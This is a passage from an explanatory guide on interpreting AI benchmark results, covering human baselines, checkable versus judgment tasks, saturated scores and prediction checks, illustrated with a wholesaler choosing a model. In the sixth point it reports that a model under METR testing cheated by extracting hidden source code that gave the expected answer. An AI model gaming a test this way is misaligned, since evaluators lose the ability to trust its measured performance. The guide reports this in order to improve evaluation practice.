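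5. Name the human group. "Human level" can otherwise mean whatever suits the writer. *GPQA Diamond* gives PhD-level experts 69.7%, while Aschenbrenner put PhDs at about 80% in their own field. Astra beats both figures, but a model that scored 75% would be above PhD level by one and below it by the other. The questions matter as well, because the Diamond set keeps only those that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. For the wholesaler, the right comparison is its own buyers, working on the same orders with the same information.

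6. Separate tasks that a program can check from judgment tasks. Checkable tasks are cheaper to make, so they usually outnumber the others and dominate the average. If a model passes 90% of 95 checkable tasks and none of five judgment tasks, its overall score is still 85.5%. Automatic checks also need a note on how the testers dealt with cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The wholesaler can check automatically whether an order adds up, but an experienced buyer should judge whether it was wise.

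7. Mark what is saturated and what is unmeasured. A saturated score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. A blank can mislead too, because readers may take it for a failure or fill it in from another model. METR warns that its list of time horizons isn't a complete record of the most capable models, since it can't test them all. Other models' ratios would put Astra's missing 80% horizon at roughly four to eight hours, but that would be a guess about Astra, not a measurement.

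Writers can also attribute one model's score to another by mistake. MindStudio says Astra gets 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4 without written reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a half-hour horizon under the same restriction. OpenAI's announcement gives 83.0% as Sol's ordinary score, so MindStudio may have confused the two models.

8. Use the profile to predict results on new tasks, then check the predictions. This guards against a profile that only describes the tests behind it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a new version that used flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, while Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The order of the two models carried over, but the level didn't, perhaps because the models had seen some of the older flaws in training or because the new ones were harder.

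The wholesaler can run the same kind of check on 50 past orders. Suppose its profile predicts that a buyer would approve 80% of Astra's choices, or about 40. Chance alone would rarely bring the number below 34. If the buyer approves only 25, the profile is wrong about this kind of work, even if it fits the benchmarks well.

A high rank does not replace this trial. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest general scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One of those two was GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than GPT-6 Astra, so its result doesn't belong in GPT-6 Astra's profile either.

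### A summary for the wholesaler

For this decision, most of the table's highest scores matter least. The wholesaler has no theorems to prove, and a general score would only help it choose between models. It also has to treat the week-long horizon cautiously, because Naam found much shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal work. A summary might read:

> GPT-6 Astra can probably handle software and data work that a program can check, including some jobs that would take a freelancer days. Its success rate on week-long jobs is not reported. On questions people find easy, it answered 96.8% correctly on a single try and 83.4% (±6 points) correctly on all 16 tries, so staff should check routine work where errors would be serious. In simulated buying, it earned 21% more than a fixed rule but 28% less than a program based on experienced buyers. No human buyers took the test. Science and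 mathematics tests are saturated, and its judgment is unknown. It would be sensible to test it on past orders before letting it place new ones.
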